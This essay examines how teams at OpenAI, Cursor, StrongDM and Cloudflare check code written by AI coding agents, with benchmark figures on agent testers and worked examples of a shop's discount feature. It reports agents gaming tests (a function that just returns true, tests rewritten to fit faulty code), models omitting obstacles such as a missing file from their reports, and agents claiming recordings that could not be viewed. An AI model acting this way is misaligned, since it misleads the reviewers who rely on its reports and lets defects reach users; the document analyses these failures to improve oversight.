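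Even with Electron, the setup was hard to build. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a summary of a later interview with Lopopolo, describes an isolated Linux system with a simulated display, extra software on the engineers' Macs, and a separate program to record the video. Kotliarskyi, an engineer who joined the team in 2026, writes in *Building Symphony* that recording the agent's tests was the tricky part. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 came with a built-in ability to look at a screen and operate a computer, so the team could discard most of its custom setup. The Sora team's problem, that Codex couldn't see the app run, was a limit of the tools of 2025, though an agent that can see a screen may still misjudge what it sees.

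### What people went on checking

Böckeler (2026), an engineer at Thoughtworks, objects in *Harness Engineering* that all the measures Lopopolo describes serve the internal quality of the code and that "verification of functionality and behaviour" is missing.

This objection goes too far as a description of the harness, because Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing bugs and testing fixes in the running app. Böckeler counts the browser access as a way of giving the agent information. But the objection is partly right, because Lopopolo explains how an agent can go through a flow but says little about how the team chose the flows, what counted as a correct result, or how often a fix that Codex had approved turned out to be wrong.

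Later accounts fill part of the gap. In the conference talk, Lopopolo credits a product-minded engineer with writing down how to make a testing plan. This required the team to document every feature and the most important user flows. Every user-visible change then needed a plan, which also specified the screenshots or videos the agent had to attach to its pull request. An automated reviewer checked that they were attached. The engineer's judgment about what to test was thus applied to each of these changes, but only the part the engineer had managed to write down.

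A person also had to approve a smoke test, a short check that the main functions work, before each release. Lopopolo told Latent Space that this was possible because the team released a desktop app in versions, unlike a website that changes with every merge. The smoke test covers the finished program that users install, which may lack a file or fail to start on another computer. An agent that starts the app from its working copy doesn't test that program. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the AI Engineer conference's own summary of the talk, agents were at first weak at testing the finished program because they lacked the tools and instructions to download and open it.

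People still looked at some of the code, but mostly after it had merged. Lopopolo compares himself to the technical head of a 500-person organisation, who reads a sample of the code to find out where teams are struggling. A sample can reveal a habit that appears in many changes, but it will probably miss a single dangerous mistake, such as a missing permission check, which will already have merged. According to ZenML's summary, people still reviewed complex plans and the definitions of interfaces between parts of the program before merging.

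One rejected change shows why somebody had to check how the code was structured. The team's designer wanted to find out how users would like to schedule tasks for the agent, and had Codex build the feature. To make the screen work, Codex also had to build a scheduler, and Lopopolo recalls that at some point it ended up in the user interface code. He expected to regret this later, so the team reversed the change. A video of the feature might have looked fine, because the fault was in the code's structure, like the duplicated discount calculation in the shop.

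The team then agreed that the designer would build new screens with nothing working behind them. The team would learn from users' clicks whether the feature was worth building, and engineers could build the working code. A product manager was more successful with a feature that let users teach the agent about their work. The team discussed the written proposal at the start of one week and saw a working version at the end, and users had the feature the next week. Lopopolo attributes this to strict boundaries between the parts of the program, which kept the manager's change from becoming entangled with other parts.

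By April 2026 the team was using Symphony, a program that assigns an agent to every open task on the team's planning board. In *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration*, Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) write that engineers had trouble keeping track of more than three to five Codex sessions at a time. With Symphony, a manager or designer describes a feature and gets back a packet for review, including a video of the feature working in the real product. If a reviewer rejects the result, Symphony can discard the whole attempt and have an agent start again. Kotliarskyi and colleagues admit that agents sometimes produced something completely wrong because nobody corrected them along the way. The team added end-to-end tests and smoke tests in response, and engineers kept the ambiguous tasks for themselves.

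### What it cost

The desktop app's harness didn't save time at first. Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half he worked at about a tenth of the speed he would have by hand. Early versions of Codex couldn't put a feature together, so the engineers kept stopping to build whatever it lacked. Before it could read outage reports in Slack, the company's chat program, they had to build a safe way to store passwords. Yet Lopopolo also estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. If both figures hold, the team must have worked at about fourteen times the speed of hand-coding for the rest of the five months.

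The engineers also restructured the code to suit the agent. They divided it into 750 packages, which Lopopolo considers normal for an organisation of thousands. When a new version of Codex waited less time for slow commands, they spent a week replacing the build system (the tools that turn source code into a running program) until a build took less than a minute. Lopopolo wants engineers to use over a billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each day. Latent Space prices that at $2,000 to $3,000. At that rate, the five billion tokens used to build Sora for Android would have cost $10,000 to $15,000.

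Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including the bad ones, so poor code spreads. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, removing it, and Lopopolo writes that this didn't scale. They then wrote their preferences as rules, for example that agents should use shared code instead of writing their own version of it. Codex now searches the repository regularly for violations and opens small pull requests to correct them. A person can review most of these in under a minute, and they merge automatically. This might catch the shop's duplicated discount calculation, if the agent recognises that the four differently written copies do the same thing.

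The team also lost some understanding of its code. Lopopolo admits that he often lost track of what the code looked like. A colleague once replaced the connection between Codex and the app's browser, and he didn't find out for about three weeks because everything kept working. The team met for 45 minutes every day to tell one another what had changed. This is what Agarwal and colleagues call comprehension debt. Lopopolo seems untroubled by it as long as agents can read the code, but he also writes that nobody knows how well the structure of such a program will hold up over the years.

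### What a company's own figures can show

Both accounts come from people who built the product and work for the company that sells the agent they used. Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading others that AI can maintain code. The accounts are still good evidence that such projects are possible. Four engineers released an Android app in 28 days, and a small team built a program that hundreds of people used, with none of the code written by hand.

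The two projects are weak evidence about what made the work fast, because neither had a comparison group. Hum and Marsan believe that an app like Sora would normally take many engineers several months. But their team began with a finished iPhone app and working servers, which had already settled most questions about the product, and they describe the four engineers as a strong team. Without Codex, the same four might have needed three months, or much less. Lopopolo's "tenth of the time" also depends on an estimate of how long a project that never took place would have lasted.

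Improvements that coincide with a new model also can't be credited to the harness alone. The desktop team merged about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day at the end of December 2025. In January, with GPT-5.2 and no other changes to the repository, the figure rose to between five and ten. Lopopolo argues, however, that the harness let the team benefit from each new model straight away.

Sources disagree on how much each engineer's output rose. Lopopolo wrote in February, and said again to Latent Space, that each engineer merged 3.5 pull requests a day, or about 17 in a five-day week. If that is right, the increase to the 70 a week that Tessl reports was fourfold. Tessl gives 3.5 as the weekly figure, which would make the increase twentyfold, but that rate can't be right for the project's first five months. Merging 1,500 pull requests at 3.5 a week would take about 430 weeks of one engineer's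 time, and a team of three to seven had between 66 and 154 engineer-weeks in that period.

Pull requests are a poor measure of progress. Splitting a change in two doubles the count, and the small automatic clean-ups presumably count as well. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose sixfold on some OpenAI teams in their first three weeks with Symphony, but they don't report what happened on the others. They also say that Symphony made it easy to try out ideas and throw most of them away. Some of the extra activity was therefore never going to reach users, though this may be a sensible way to work.

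Kotliarskyi came closer to a comparison when he tested Symphony on a simple to-do app that had no special preparation for agents. One agent kept inventing new features, and others built them. The agents broke each other's work, got stuck on conflicting changes and struggled even to get the app running. This supports the team's view that a good model isn't enough without the preparation. But this was a single test on a different product, with no people deciding what to build, so it can't show which part of the preparation made the difference.

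OpenAI has not published two figures that would help in judging the testing itself: how many defects users reported per hundred changes before and after Codex could drive the app, and how often the human smoke test stopped a release. The only measure of quality in the two accounts is Sora's crash-free rate, and people did the testing on that project. The desktop app's users were mostly colleagues, who could report faults directly to the people who built it. Lopopolo defends merging with few checks by arguing that his agents can correct mistakes quickly, but he says the practice would be irresponsible for a team that produces less.

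## How reliable are agents' recordings, screenshots and verdicts

Other companies now sell agents that record video of their own tests, as Codex did for OpenAI's desktop team. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents judge a running program.

### What a recording proves

In February 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, introduced cloud agents that can start the program they are changing, operate it with a mouse and keyboard, and record the screen. Each agent works on a virtual machine (a simulated computer). Nelle and Robbins write in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that such agents create more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally. The agents attach videos, screenshots and logs, which reviewers can use to check the result before they turn to the diff, according to Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*. Agents from Warp, another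 company, also attach up to ten screenshots to a pull request, according to Warp's *Computer Use*.

A recording shows that the program worked once, along a path chosen by the agent that wrote the change. In one of Nelle and Robbins's examples, an agent replaced a fixed label with one that shows the number of errors in a file. It then tested a file with several errors and a file with none. Those tests don't show whether a file with one error gets the incorrect label "Found 1 errors". If an agent overlooked the singular when writing the label, it will probably overlook it again when choosing what to record.

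The program in the video can also differ from the one the agent submits. To test another feature, Cursor's agent bypassed a feature flag, a switch that hides a feature from users, and restored it before submitting the change. This is a reasonable way to reach a hidden page, but the video can't show whether the flag works.

A recording can miss a fault if it stops too early or is made at the wrong time of day. *The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (2026) describes Zabriskie, a concert app whose developer has agents write most of the code. When users tapped a button to say they were going to a show, the app confirmed it and saved their attendance. It was also supposed to post the news where their friends would see it, but for some shows the post failed silently. The tests had passed, and the developer had read the diff and found nothing wrong. A video that ended at the confirmation would also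 have looked fine. A time zone bug also made the livestream button disappear every evening, so a recording made during the day would have shown it working.

A video of one feature also can't show what the change broke elsewhere. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents extend 32 web apps through ten successive requests each, and repeated one older test after every new request. About 5% of previously passing tests failed when repeated, though the automated judge may have been wrong about some of these. Zabriskie's developer therefore wants saved tests for the old features as well as a video of the new one.

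Cursor's *Capabilities* explains that a reviewer can take over the agent's desktop and try something the agent didn't, such as a file with one error. This takes longer than watching a video but less time than setting up the program on another computer.

Testing may also improve the code before any person sees it. In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), 16 models built web apps from written descriptions. Models that used a browser more often while they worked tended to build better apps (a correlation of 0.72), even after the researchers accounted for how long each model took. This doesn't prove that testing improved the apps, because better models may simply test more.

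### Three kinds of visual check

A pixel comparison counts how many pixels in a screenshot differ from an approved image, called the baseline. It needs a tolerance because two computers can draw the same letter slightly differently. Suppose the shop's tool ignores changes to less than 0.1% of the screen. A phone screenshot of 390 by 844 pixels has 329,160 pixels, so up to 329 can change without an alarm. Two digits that each measure 10 by 16 pixels cover only 320, so the total could change from $10.79 to $10.80 unnoticed. A stricter tolerance would catch the wrong price, but it would also raise an alarm over a new date or a slightly different font.

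A new feature has no baseline. The first screenshot with the discount field will differ from the approved image, so somebody has to approve a new one. If that person doesn't notice that the field covers the "Pay" button, the faulty screenshot becomes the baseline, and the tool will flag a difference when somebody fixes the fault.

Another method compares the page's structure instead of its image. This catches a wrong digit even when the visual difference is tiny, but it can miss the covered button because the structure still lists it. It also raises false alarms when a programmer reorganises the structure without changing how the page looks.

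A vision model, an AI model that interprets images, can compare a screenshot with a design or a written requirement. It needs no earlier screenshot and can ignore a changed date. But it may overlook small differences or take a requirement too literally. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a page that needed a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration". The page had the stars but called the category "Presentation". The instructions were to accept equivalent features. A person accepted the page, but a language model and a testing agent both rejected it.

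Vision models do better when they can compare an app with a correct version. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in web apps, repeated the same steps in a correct and a faulty copy, and had a model compare the screenshots. People later confirmed 95 of the 103 faults they checked. The model also had a description of each fault, but a reviewer of a new feature usually has neither a description nor a correct copy.

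A screen can look correct even when the stored data is wrong. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) includes an exercise with a small form for saving notes. In one faulty version, the page shows a message that note N001 was saved, but the form actually stores N002, and a screenshot can't show the error. In another, the right note is already in storage but an overlay covers the "Submit" button, so a check of the stored data alone would pass. The exercise therefore checks the screen, the click and the stored data against results the author set before writing the form.

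### When the agent knows what to check

Testing is easiest for an agent when it has a list of steps and the expected result of each. Tran and colleagues compared agents with people on 1,401 such steps in 18 apps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, agreed with the human reviewers on 86.4% of the steps, nearly as often as the reviewers agreed with one another (88.6% to 93.6%).

GPT-5.2, also from 2025, agreed with people on only 36.1% of the steps, which is worse than tossing a coin, yet it tied for third among the 16 models at building apps. A model that writes good software may still judge it poorly, so a team should compare the model's verdicts with people's before relying on them.

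The verdict also depends on how the results of individual steps are combined. Tran and colleagues count a user flow as working if at least 90% of its steps succeed, so a ten-step checkout could pass even if the payment failed. That may be acceptable for ranking models, but a shop would want a failed payment to block the change.

Nukrai and colleagues had people audit 300 verdicts by an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026. The auditors agreed with the agent 95.0% of the time when screenshots were enough to judge the verdict, but only 38.5% of the time on the 39 verdicts that required inspecting the live app. That is a small sample, and those cases were probably harder. Still, a reviewer who looks only at screenshots can't check the kind of verdict that the auditors disagreed with most often.

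The audit also leaves out tests that involve dragging, sliders, hovering or keyboard navigation. The researchers excluded these after inspecting about 200 trial runs, because the testing agent could only click and type. Many people who can't use a mouse depend on keyboard navigation, so a team still has to test it another way.

Li and colleagues compared reading code with running it by having models decide, in 502 cases, whether a web page could do a particular thing. GPT-4.1 read the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, tried the page. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but the agent approved fewer broken features and rejected more working ones. Of the features GPT-4.1 approved, 28% didn't work, compared with 18% of those the agent approved. The agent rejected about 30% of the features that did work, often because it had failed to operate the page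 properly, while GPT-4.1 rejected only 10%. Both models date from 2025, and newer agents are much better at operating a screen.

Judging overall quality was harder still. Li and colleagues also showed models 654 pairs of web apps and asked which was better. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts' preference 70.3% of the time when given both the code and a screenshot of each app, compared with 84.6% for people. Its agreement was 69.6% with only the code and 60.6% with only the screenshots.

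### When the agent has to find the faults

An agent that tests a new change often has to decide what could go wrong. In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 AI-built apps, along with the instructions used to create them, and had the agents write a list of checks and carry them out. GPT-5.1, which had the best overall score, found a third of the faults, and only about a quarter of the faults it reported were real. All the models left out at least a third of the checks that people had thought necessary. They also mistook slow loading for a fault, and they tended to pass a feature when they had seen no evidence either way.

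GPT-5.1 found 63.4% of the faults when people supplied the list of checks, compared with 33.3% when they didn't. This supports Jain's proposal that people write acceptance criteria before the agent starts, because the improvement came from people's knowledge of what ought to happen.

Newer agents find more faults. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a test in which agents received only a running web app, with no instructions about what it should do, and had 300 actions to explore it. The 20 apps contained 95 planted faults modelled on real bug fixes. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 72.6% of them. The same model found 42.1% with simpler software around it, so the surrounding software made a large difference. The result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.1's, because the apps and faults were different.

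Claude Code reached the location of 94.7% of the faults, so it rarely missed one by failing to get to the right place. It found 90.9% of the layout faults, but only four of the eight faults that became visible after it had left the screen where it triggered them. In one such case, a new storage folder appeared correctly in a list, but the log on another page recorded the wrong name. Zabriskie's missing posts were a fault of this kind.

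Agents with the simpler software produced some false passes. One tested a Roman numeral converter with the number 421, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter "works normally". Another clicked on a contact called Alex John, which opened a conversation with Taylor, and typed "Hello Taylor!". A third saw that a form stayed open after it had created an item, and assumed that the designers wanted users to create several in a row. In all three cases the evidence was on the screen, but the agents adjusted their expectations to match what the program did. A person watching the recordings might have noticed the mistakes.

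Using several agents was of limited help because they tended to miss the same faults. Claude Code found 69 of the 95 faults, six other agents together found eight more, and no agent found the remaining 18.

False alarms are harder to count, because the apps also had faults that nobody had planted. Claude Code filed 237 reports, and 31.2% of them matched a planted fault. The researchers examined 20 of the others and found that 11 described real faults. The agent was therefore right more than 31.2% of the time, but a person would still have to sort the real faults from the false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested no OpenAI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model's ability to build a website and check that all its functions work, but gives no comparable figure for faults found.

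### What agents leave out of their reports

An agent's verdict may also depend on something it doesn't mention. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

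In the shop, such an omission could make a video useless. Suppose the agent can't connect to the payment service and replaces it with a small program that accepts every order. The video will show a successful purchase even if the real service rejects every order with a discount. Unless the agent mentions the substitution, the reviewer can discover it only from the code or the logs.

Sometimes the evidence is missing. In the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user describes agents that reported finishing a recording when there was no way to view it. The agents may have made the recording and failed to upload it, but either way the reviewer had nothing to check. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* describes a similar problem in an ordinary script that scored web pages for speed, accessibility and other qualities. An early version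 skipped any missing score, so a page with no accessibility score could pass.

A team can guard against this by making the agent mark each check as passed, failed or not tested, and by treating a pass without evidence as not tested. The agent should also list anything it bypassed or replaced. A second program can confirm that the evidence files exist and open, but somebody still has to judge whether they show the right thing.

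### How many bad changes get through

False passes are more dangerous than false alarms, because a person will look again at a change that the agent flags but perhaps not at one that it passes. Suppose coding agents submit 100 changes and 20 are defective. A testing agent catches 80% of the defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones:

| Agent's decision | Defective changes | Good changes | Total |
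|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Send to a person | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The person has 24 changes to check instead of 100, and two thirds of those 24 are defective. Of the 76 changes the agent passes, four are defective, or about 5%, compared with 20% without any check. Whether that is good enough depends on what the four defects do, since one of them might be the missing permission check.

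The share of passed changes that are bad depends heavily on the agent's catch rate, and also on the quality of the code. If the agent catches only half the defective changes, as Claude Code did with faults that appeared on a later screen, ten of the 82 changes it passes (12%) are bad. If it still catches 80% but 40 of the 100 changes are defective, eight of the 62 it passes (13%) are bad.

A second testing agent would catch about three of the original four bad changes if its mistakes were unrelated to the first agent's. If it tends to miss the same problems, it may catch none of the four and wrongly flag more good changes.

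The team could instead have a person check a random sample of the passed changes, but if four of the 76 are bad, a sample of ten will miss all four 56% of the time. Planting known faults in a copy of the product, as Wang and colleagues did, measures the catch rate more directly, but a precise estimate requires a fair number of faults. If an agent finds 16 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

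## StrongDM: user scenarios and copies of outside services

Agents find more faults when people tell them what to check. StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's servers and databases, built a development process on that idea. People describe what users should be able to do, agents write the code, and other agents try it out. StrongDM writes on its blog that "validation replaces code review".

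*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) is a StrongDM team's account of its own work. McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on July 14, 2025. They call their system a software factory, and its rules forbid people to write or review code.

McCarthy traces the idea to October 2024, when Anthropic updated its model Claude 3.5. Until then, an agent that worked alone for a long time accumulated misunderstandings and duplicated code until the program failed. With the new version, he says, long runs began to make programs better instead of worse. He admits the ban on handwritten code began as only a hunch. The factory belonged to StrongDM's AI lab and did not yet produce the company's main product.

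### Why ordinary tests failed

The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents found ways around them. McCarthy's example is code that simply returns "true". Suppose the shop has one test for its discount codes, which checks that the program accepts the valid code SPRING15. An agent could pass it with this:

```
def code_is_valid(code):
    return True
```

The function also accepts expired codes and codes that never existed. A second test with an expired code would expose the problem, but the agent could then write a function that rejects only that code.

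Tests usually sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code. For this reason, Osmani advises reading changes to tests with extra care. Someone reading the diff might notice either trick, but StrongDM's second rule meant that nobody read it.

### From tests to scenarios

The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which are stories about a user completing a task from start to finish. The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, traces the method to Cem Kaner's work on scenario testing from 2003. Applied to the shop, it might work like this:

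1. A person writes a story. A customer with a $12.70 basket enters a 15% discount code, sees the new price before paying, and pays $10.79.
2. The team stores the story outside the repository, where the coding agent can't read it.
3. The coding agent builds the feature from a separate specification.
4. Test agents play the customer many times and vary the route. One enters the code before choosing a delivery method, and another removes the code and enters it again.
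5. A model examines the record of each run and decides whether the customer would probably have been satisfied.
6. The team calculates the satisfaction score, which is the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. The coding agent works on the failures, and the cycle repeats.

The second step borrows from machine learning, where researchers hold back some data to test whether a model has learned a general rule or memorised its examples. Willison compares it to hiring an outside team of testers, which is effective but expensive. However, if the coding agent gets a detailed explanation of every failure, those explanations will gradually reveal what the hidden scenarios contain. A team could guard against this by keeping a second set of scenarios that it uses only before a release. McCarthy says the scenarios are "often" outside the codebase, so some of them may not have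 been hidden.

StrongDM uses a model as the judge because much of its software contains agents, whose answers vary from run to run. A test that demands one exact answer would reject many good ones. The price at a checkout is either right or wrong, so the shop would do better to check it with an ordinary comparison and use the model for questions like whether an error message makes sense. The model can also misjudge, and every false pass raises the score.

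### What an average can hide

Suppose the shop's test agents complete 1,000 runs:

| Scenario | Runs | Satisfactory runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay with a valid code on the website | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Pay with a valid code in the iOS app | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| Pay with a valid code in the Android app | 200 | 198 | 99% |
| Enter an expired code and get a clear message | 80 | 79 | 99% |
| Pay with a valid code on a small phone with large text | 20 | 0 | 0% |
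| All scenarios | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

The satisfaction score is 97%, yet customers with small phones and large text can never pay, because the code field covers the "Pay" button. A shop where every flow fails 3% of the time would get the same score, but its customers could usually succeed by trying again.

Giving each scenario equal weight would lower the score to about 79% and make the problem easier to see. But if the shop had 50 scenarios, one that always failed would lower the average by only two points. The team therefore needs a minimum score for each scenario as well as an overall score, though McCarthy doesn't mention such a minimum.

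For some scenarios the minimum score has to be 100%. Suppose an ordinary customer tries to create a discount code through the API and succeeds in one run out of a hundred. The scenario scores 99%, but the shop has a security hole. This matters a great deal for StrongDM, whose customers rely on its software to keep unauthorized people out.

### Copies of Okta, Slack and other services

The software Willison saw managed people's permissions across services run by other companies. A scenario might begin when a new employee appears in Okta, which handles staff logins, and end when that person can open the right Slack channels and Google Drive folders.

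Testing this on the real services would be slow because they limit how many requests a customer can send. If a service allowed 60 requests a minute and each run needed 30, 3,000 runs would take 25 hours. Some services also charge for requests, and thousands of invented employees might set off a service's defences against abuse.

StrongDM's team built working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira (which tracks tasks), Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, which it calls the Digital Twin Universe. As Willison understood it, the team gave its agents the full public documentation of a service's API and had them write a program that answers the same requests. The agents then added a simple user interface. A screenshot of the Slack copy shows about nine simulated employees introducing themselves within 80 seconds.

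The copies have no request limits or fees, so the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that testers can replay a run under the same conditions and try out failures that would be dangerous or impossible to cause on a live service. McCarthy writes that engineers could always have built such copies, but the work would have cost so much that they didn't suggest it to their managers. Coding agents made it affordable, but it still took effort. Taylor, who built the copies, found Slack harder to copy in some ways than all the Google services together.

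A copy is useful only if it behaves like the original. Taylor tested his copies against popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to communicate with a service, and aimed for complete compatibility. If a library works with the real Slack but not with the copy, the copy has a fault. The team also compared the copies with the live services until it stopped finding differences.

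Both checks have gaps. A client library tests only the requests it sends, and a team may stop finding differences because it has stopped looking in the right places. Because the copy has no request limits, a product that sends 1,000 requests at once may work with the copy and fail with the real service, so some runs need a copy that imposes the real limits.

The outside services also change. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News about McCarthy's account, a developer building similar copies asked how the team dealt with this. A former StrongDM customer predicted "constant breakage". StrongDM describes comparing the copies with the live services but doesn't say how often it repeats the comparison. Unless it does so regularly, the scores could stay high while the product stopped working for customers.

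### A thousand dollars a day

McCarthy tells teams that if they haven't spent at least $1,000 per engineer on tokens that day, their factory "has room for improvement". At 20 working days a month, that is $20,000 a month per engineer, or $720,000 a year for a team of three. Lopopolo's target of a billion tokens a day at OpenAI would cost two to three times as much per engineer.

The money pays for checks that people would otherwise have to do themselves or skip. Requests to the copied services cost almost nothing, but the test agents and the judge use tokens in every run. If a run costs five cents, $1,000 pays for 20,000 runs. A person who spent two minutes watching a recording of each run would need about 667 hours.

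Reading the code also takes a lot of time. CXDB, a program the team later published, has about 32,000 lines. At the pace Fagan recommended, four people would need 54 working days to inspect it. Ordinary code review is much faster but would still take up a lot of a three-person team's time.

The value of the extra runs depends on what they find. Repeating the same 50 stories 20,000 times will reveal some rare faults, but it won't reveal a requirement that all the stories leave out. McCarthy doesn't report the number of faults found per $1,000 or a comparison with a team that spent $100. One of the three engineers conceded that it is easy to spend $1,000 a day on tokens but hard to do so productively.

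Willison finds the method far less interesting if it really costs $20,000 a month per engineer, and hopes others can make it work for much less. A $200 monthly subscription is enough for him, though he doesn't have agents testing his software around the clock. A participant in the Hacker News discussion suggested that the rule against reading code might raise the cost, because code gets messier when nobody inspects it and agents need more tokens to change messy code.

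### When the builder and the judge make the same mistake

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the judge may share the coding agent's blind spots, whereas a human tester brings different assumptions from the programmer's. Jain raised the same concern about AI reviewers.

Suppose the shop's specification doesn't say whether a discount applies to the delivery charge. The coding agent applies it, the judge accepts this as reasonable, and every run passes. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent wouldn't help, because it didn't tailor its code to them.

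A Hacker News commenter made a similar objection to the copied services, saying that if an agent misunderstands an API, its copy will be wrong, and so will any test that relies on the copy. StrongDM has a good answer to this objection, because the client libraries and live services don't depend on how a model interprets the documentation.

The judge needs a similar outside check, which a person can provide by writing the expected result into the scenario. If the scenario includes the correct total of $15.79 for a customer with a $12.70 basket and a $5 delivery charge, the judge is much less likely to accept a wrong one. It's unclear how much of this StrongDM's staff did. McCarthy shows a screen for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so models probably drafted at least some of them.

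The same commenter argued that testers won't look for certain security holes unless they understand the code, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form. This goes too far, since security testers routinely try such attacks on programs whose code they have never seen. But scenarios about satisfied users will leave out attackers unless somebody thinks to include them.

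### What outsiders found in the published code

StrongDM published Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, without any code. The repository contains three documents that specify the program, along with a suggestion to have a coding agent build it. One programmer who did so got a working agent and counted 6,000 to 7,000 lines of specification. The specification is far more detailed than the ordinary work ticket that Jain considers sufficient, and someone has to check that it is correct.

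CXDB, which stores agents' conversations and the results of their work, came with its source code. Readers soon found that the instructions mentioned a ready-to-run package that didn't exist. A programmer who spent a few minutes on the part written in Rust reported several likely bugs, though nobody confirmed them in the discussion. In some places, the program searched the text of its own error messages to determine what to do next, so a harmless rewording could change its behaviour. In others, it ignored an error and continued with a default value, such as zero or an empty list.

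Ignoring errors can create dangers that scenarios easily miss. Suppose an access program fails to load its list of blocked users and continues with an empty one. Everyone who should get in still does, so the runs look satisfactory, but the blocked users get in too. To catch this, a tester would have to make the list fail to load and then try to log in as a blocked user. Someone reading the code could see the ignored error.

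A StrongDM engineer thanked the programmer, promised to have agents look for such problems, and acknowledged that human experts could still do better than the models. A few minutes' reading gave the team information that it hadn't acted on in its own process before publication, though such a short review can't establish how reliable CXDB was.

People also found faults by using the factory's website. One visitor pressed the right arrow key while looking at a picture and got the next article instead of the next picture. StrongDM says models produce everything in the project, so agents presumably built the site too. Checking the site's behaviour should catch this sort of fault, provided the checks include the arrow keys.

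PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?* summarises another criticism, from Dex Horthy, who believes that no amount of work on the tools around an agent can make these factories viable. In training, he says, models get rewarded for code that passes tests and face no penalty for making a codebase harder to maintain. Satisfaction scores don't reflect maintainability either, at least until the code becomes so tangled that new features start to fail. McCarthy claims the opposite, that long runs now improve a program, but he gives no measurements to support this. He also publishes no satisfaction scores or count of the defects that reached users.

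### Who answers for code that nobody has read

If access software fails because of an error that no person saw, it's unclear whether the engineers, the company that sold it or the supplier of the model should be liable. Stanford Law School argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. It goes too far in saying that no person wrote the tests, since it also says StrongDM's engineers designed the scenarios. But someone who has only written scenarios may not know why the software failed, even if they can explain what it was supposed to do.

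Customers would also struggle to judge the risk. A seller could truthfully say that the satisfaction score exceeded its threshold, but there is no industry standard for what score is good enough. Stanford Law School suggests that sellers might one day offer warranties based on satisfaction scores, the range of scenarios or the accuracy of the copied services, but says that insurers currently have no way to price them. A warranty based only on the average score would be of little use to the shop's customers with small phones.

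The former customer on Hacker News said the company's approach was reason enough never to recommend its product again. StrongDM partly answers this objection by putting one engineer in charge of each codebase, and nobody else submits changes to it. Customers have someone to hold responsible, but that engineer hasn't read the code either and would have to ask an agent what went wrong.

### After the sale

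On January 15, 2026, Delinea, another company that sells access controls, announced an agreement to buy StrongDM (Delinea, 2026). McCarthy published his account on February 6, while the sale was pending. Ordman (2026) reported in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that the sale closed on March 5. Ordman's announcement is about controlling what people and agents can access, and doesn't mention the factory or the three engineers.

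StrongDM's main product continues. Installation, login and support work as before for existing customers, according to Delinea's *StrongDM* page, and StrongDM's *release notes* list new fixes in May 2026. The notes don't show whether people or agents wrote those fixes, so the product's survival isn't evidence for or against the factory.

StrongDM's *Products* lists StrongDM ID among the components the factory produced. It gives people, programs and AI agents a verifiable identity. On March 19, Yubico (2026), a maker of physical security keys, announced that it and Delinea were combining StrongDM ID with those keys. The companies want to prove that a verified person authorised an agent's actions, and they name software factories as one use. Such a record would show who approved a release, though that person may never have seen the code.

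## Cloudflare's vinext: matching an API, and what passing tests left out

StrongDM's engineers had to work out for themselves what would satisfy users. A team rebuilding an existing product can learn much of this from the original's documentation and tests. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, used both to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for building websites.

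### A framework rebuilt in a week

Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, also sells hosting, and other hosts have trouble running what Next.js produces. Cloudflare responded with vinext, a replacement meant to run existing Next.js sites unchanged, which Faulkner describes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. A framework's API is the set of functions and file conventions that a site's code relies on. The sites are therefore the API's client programs, and they should work as before if vinext matches the API.

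Faulkner, an engineering manager, built the first version in under a week with Claude, for about $1,100 in tokens. He spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude and then gave it one task at a time, over more than 800 sessions. Claude wrote both the code and its tests. If the tests passed, Faulkner merged the change. Otherwise, Claude received the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the pull requests and addressed the comments. Faulkner regularly had to step in, because some changes looked right but didn't match what Next.js does.

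The project had over 1,700 unit tests and 380 end-to-end browser tests. Some came from Next.js's test suite and some from OpenNext, an older project that adapts Next.js sites to run on other hosts. These borrowed tests were especially valuable because they didn't depend on Claude's understanding of Next.js.

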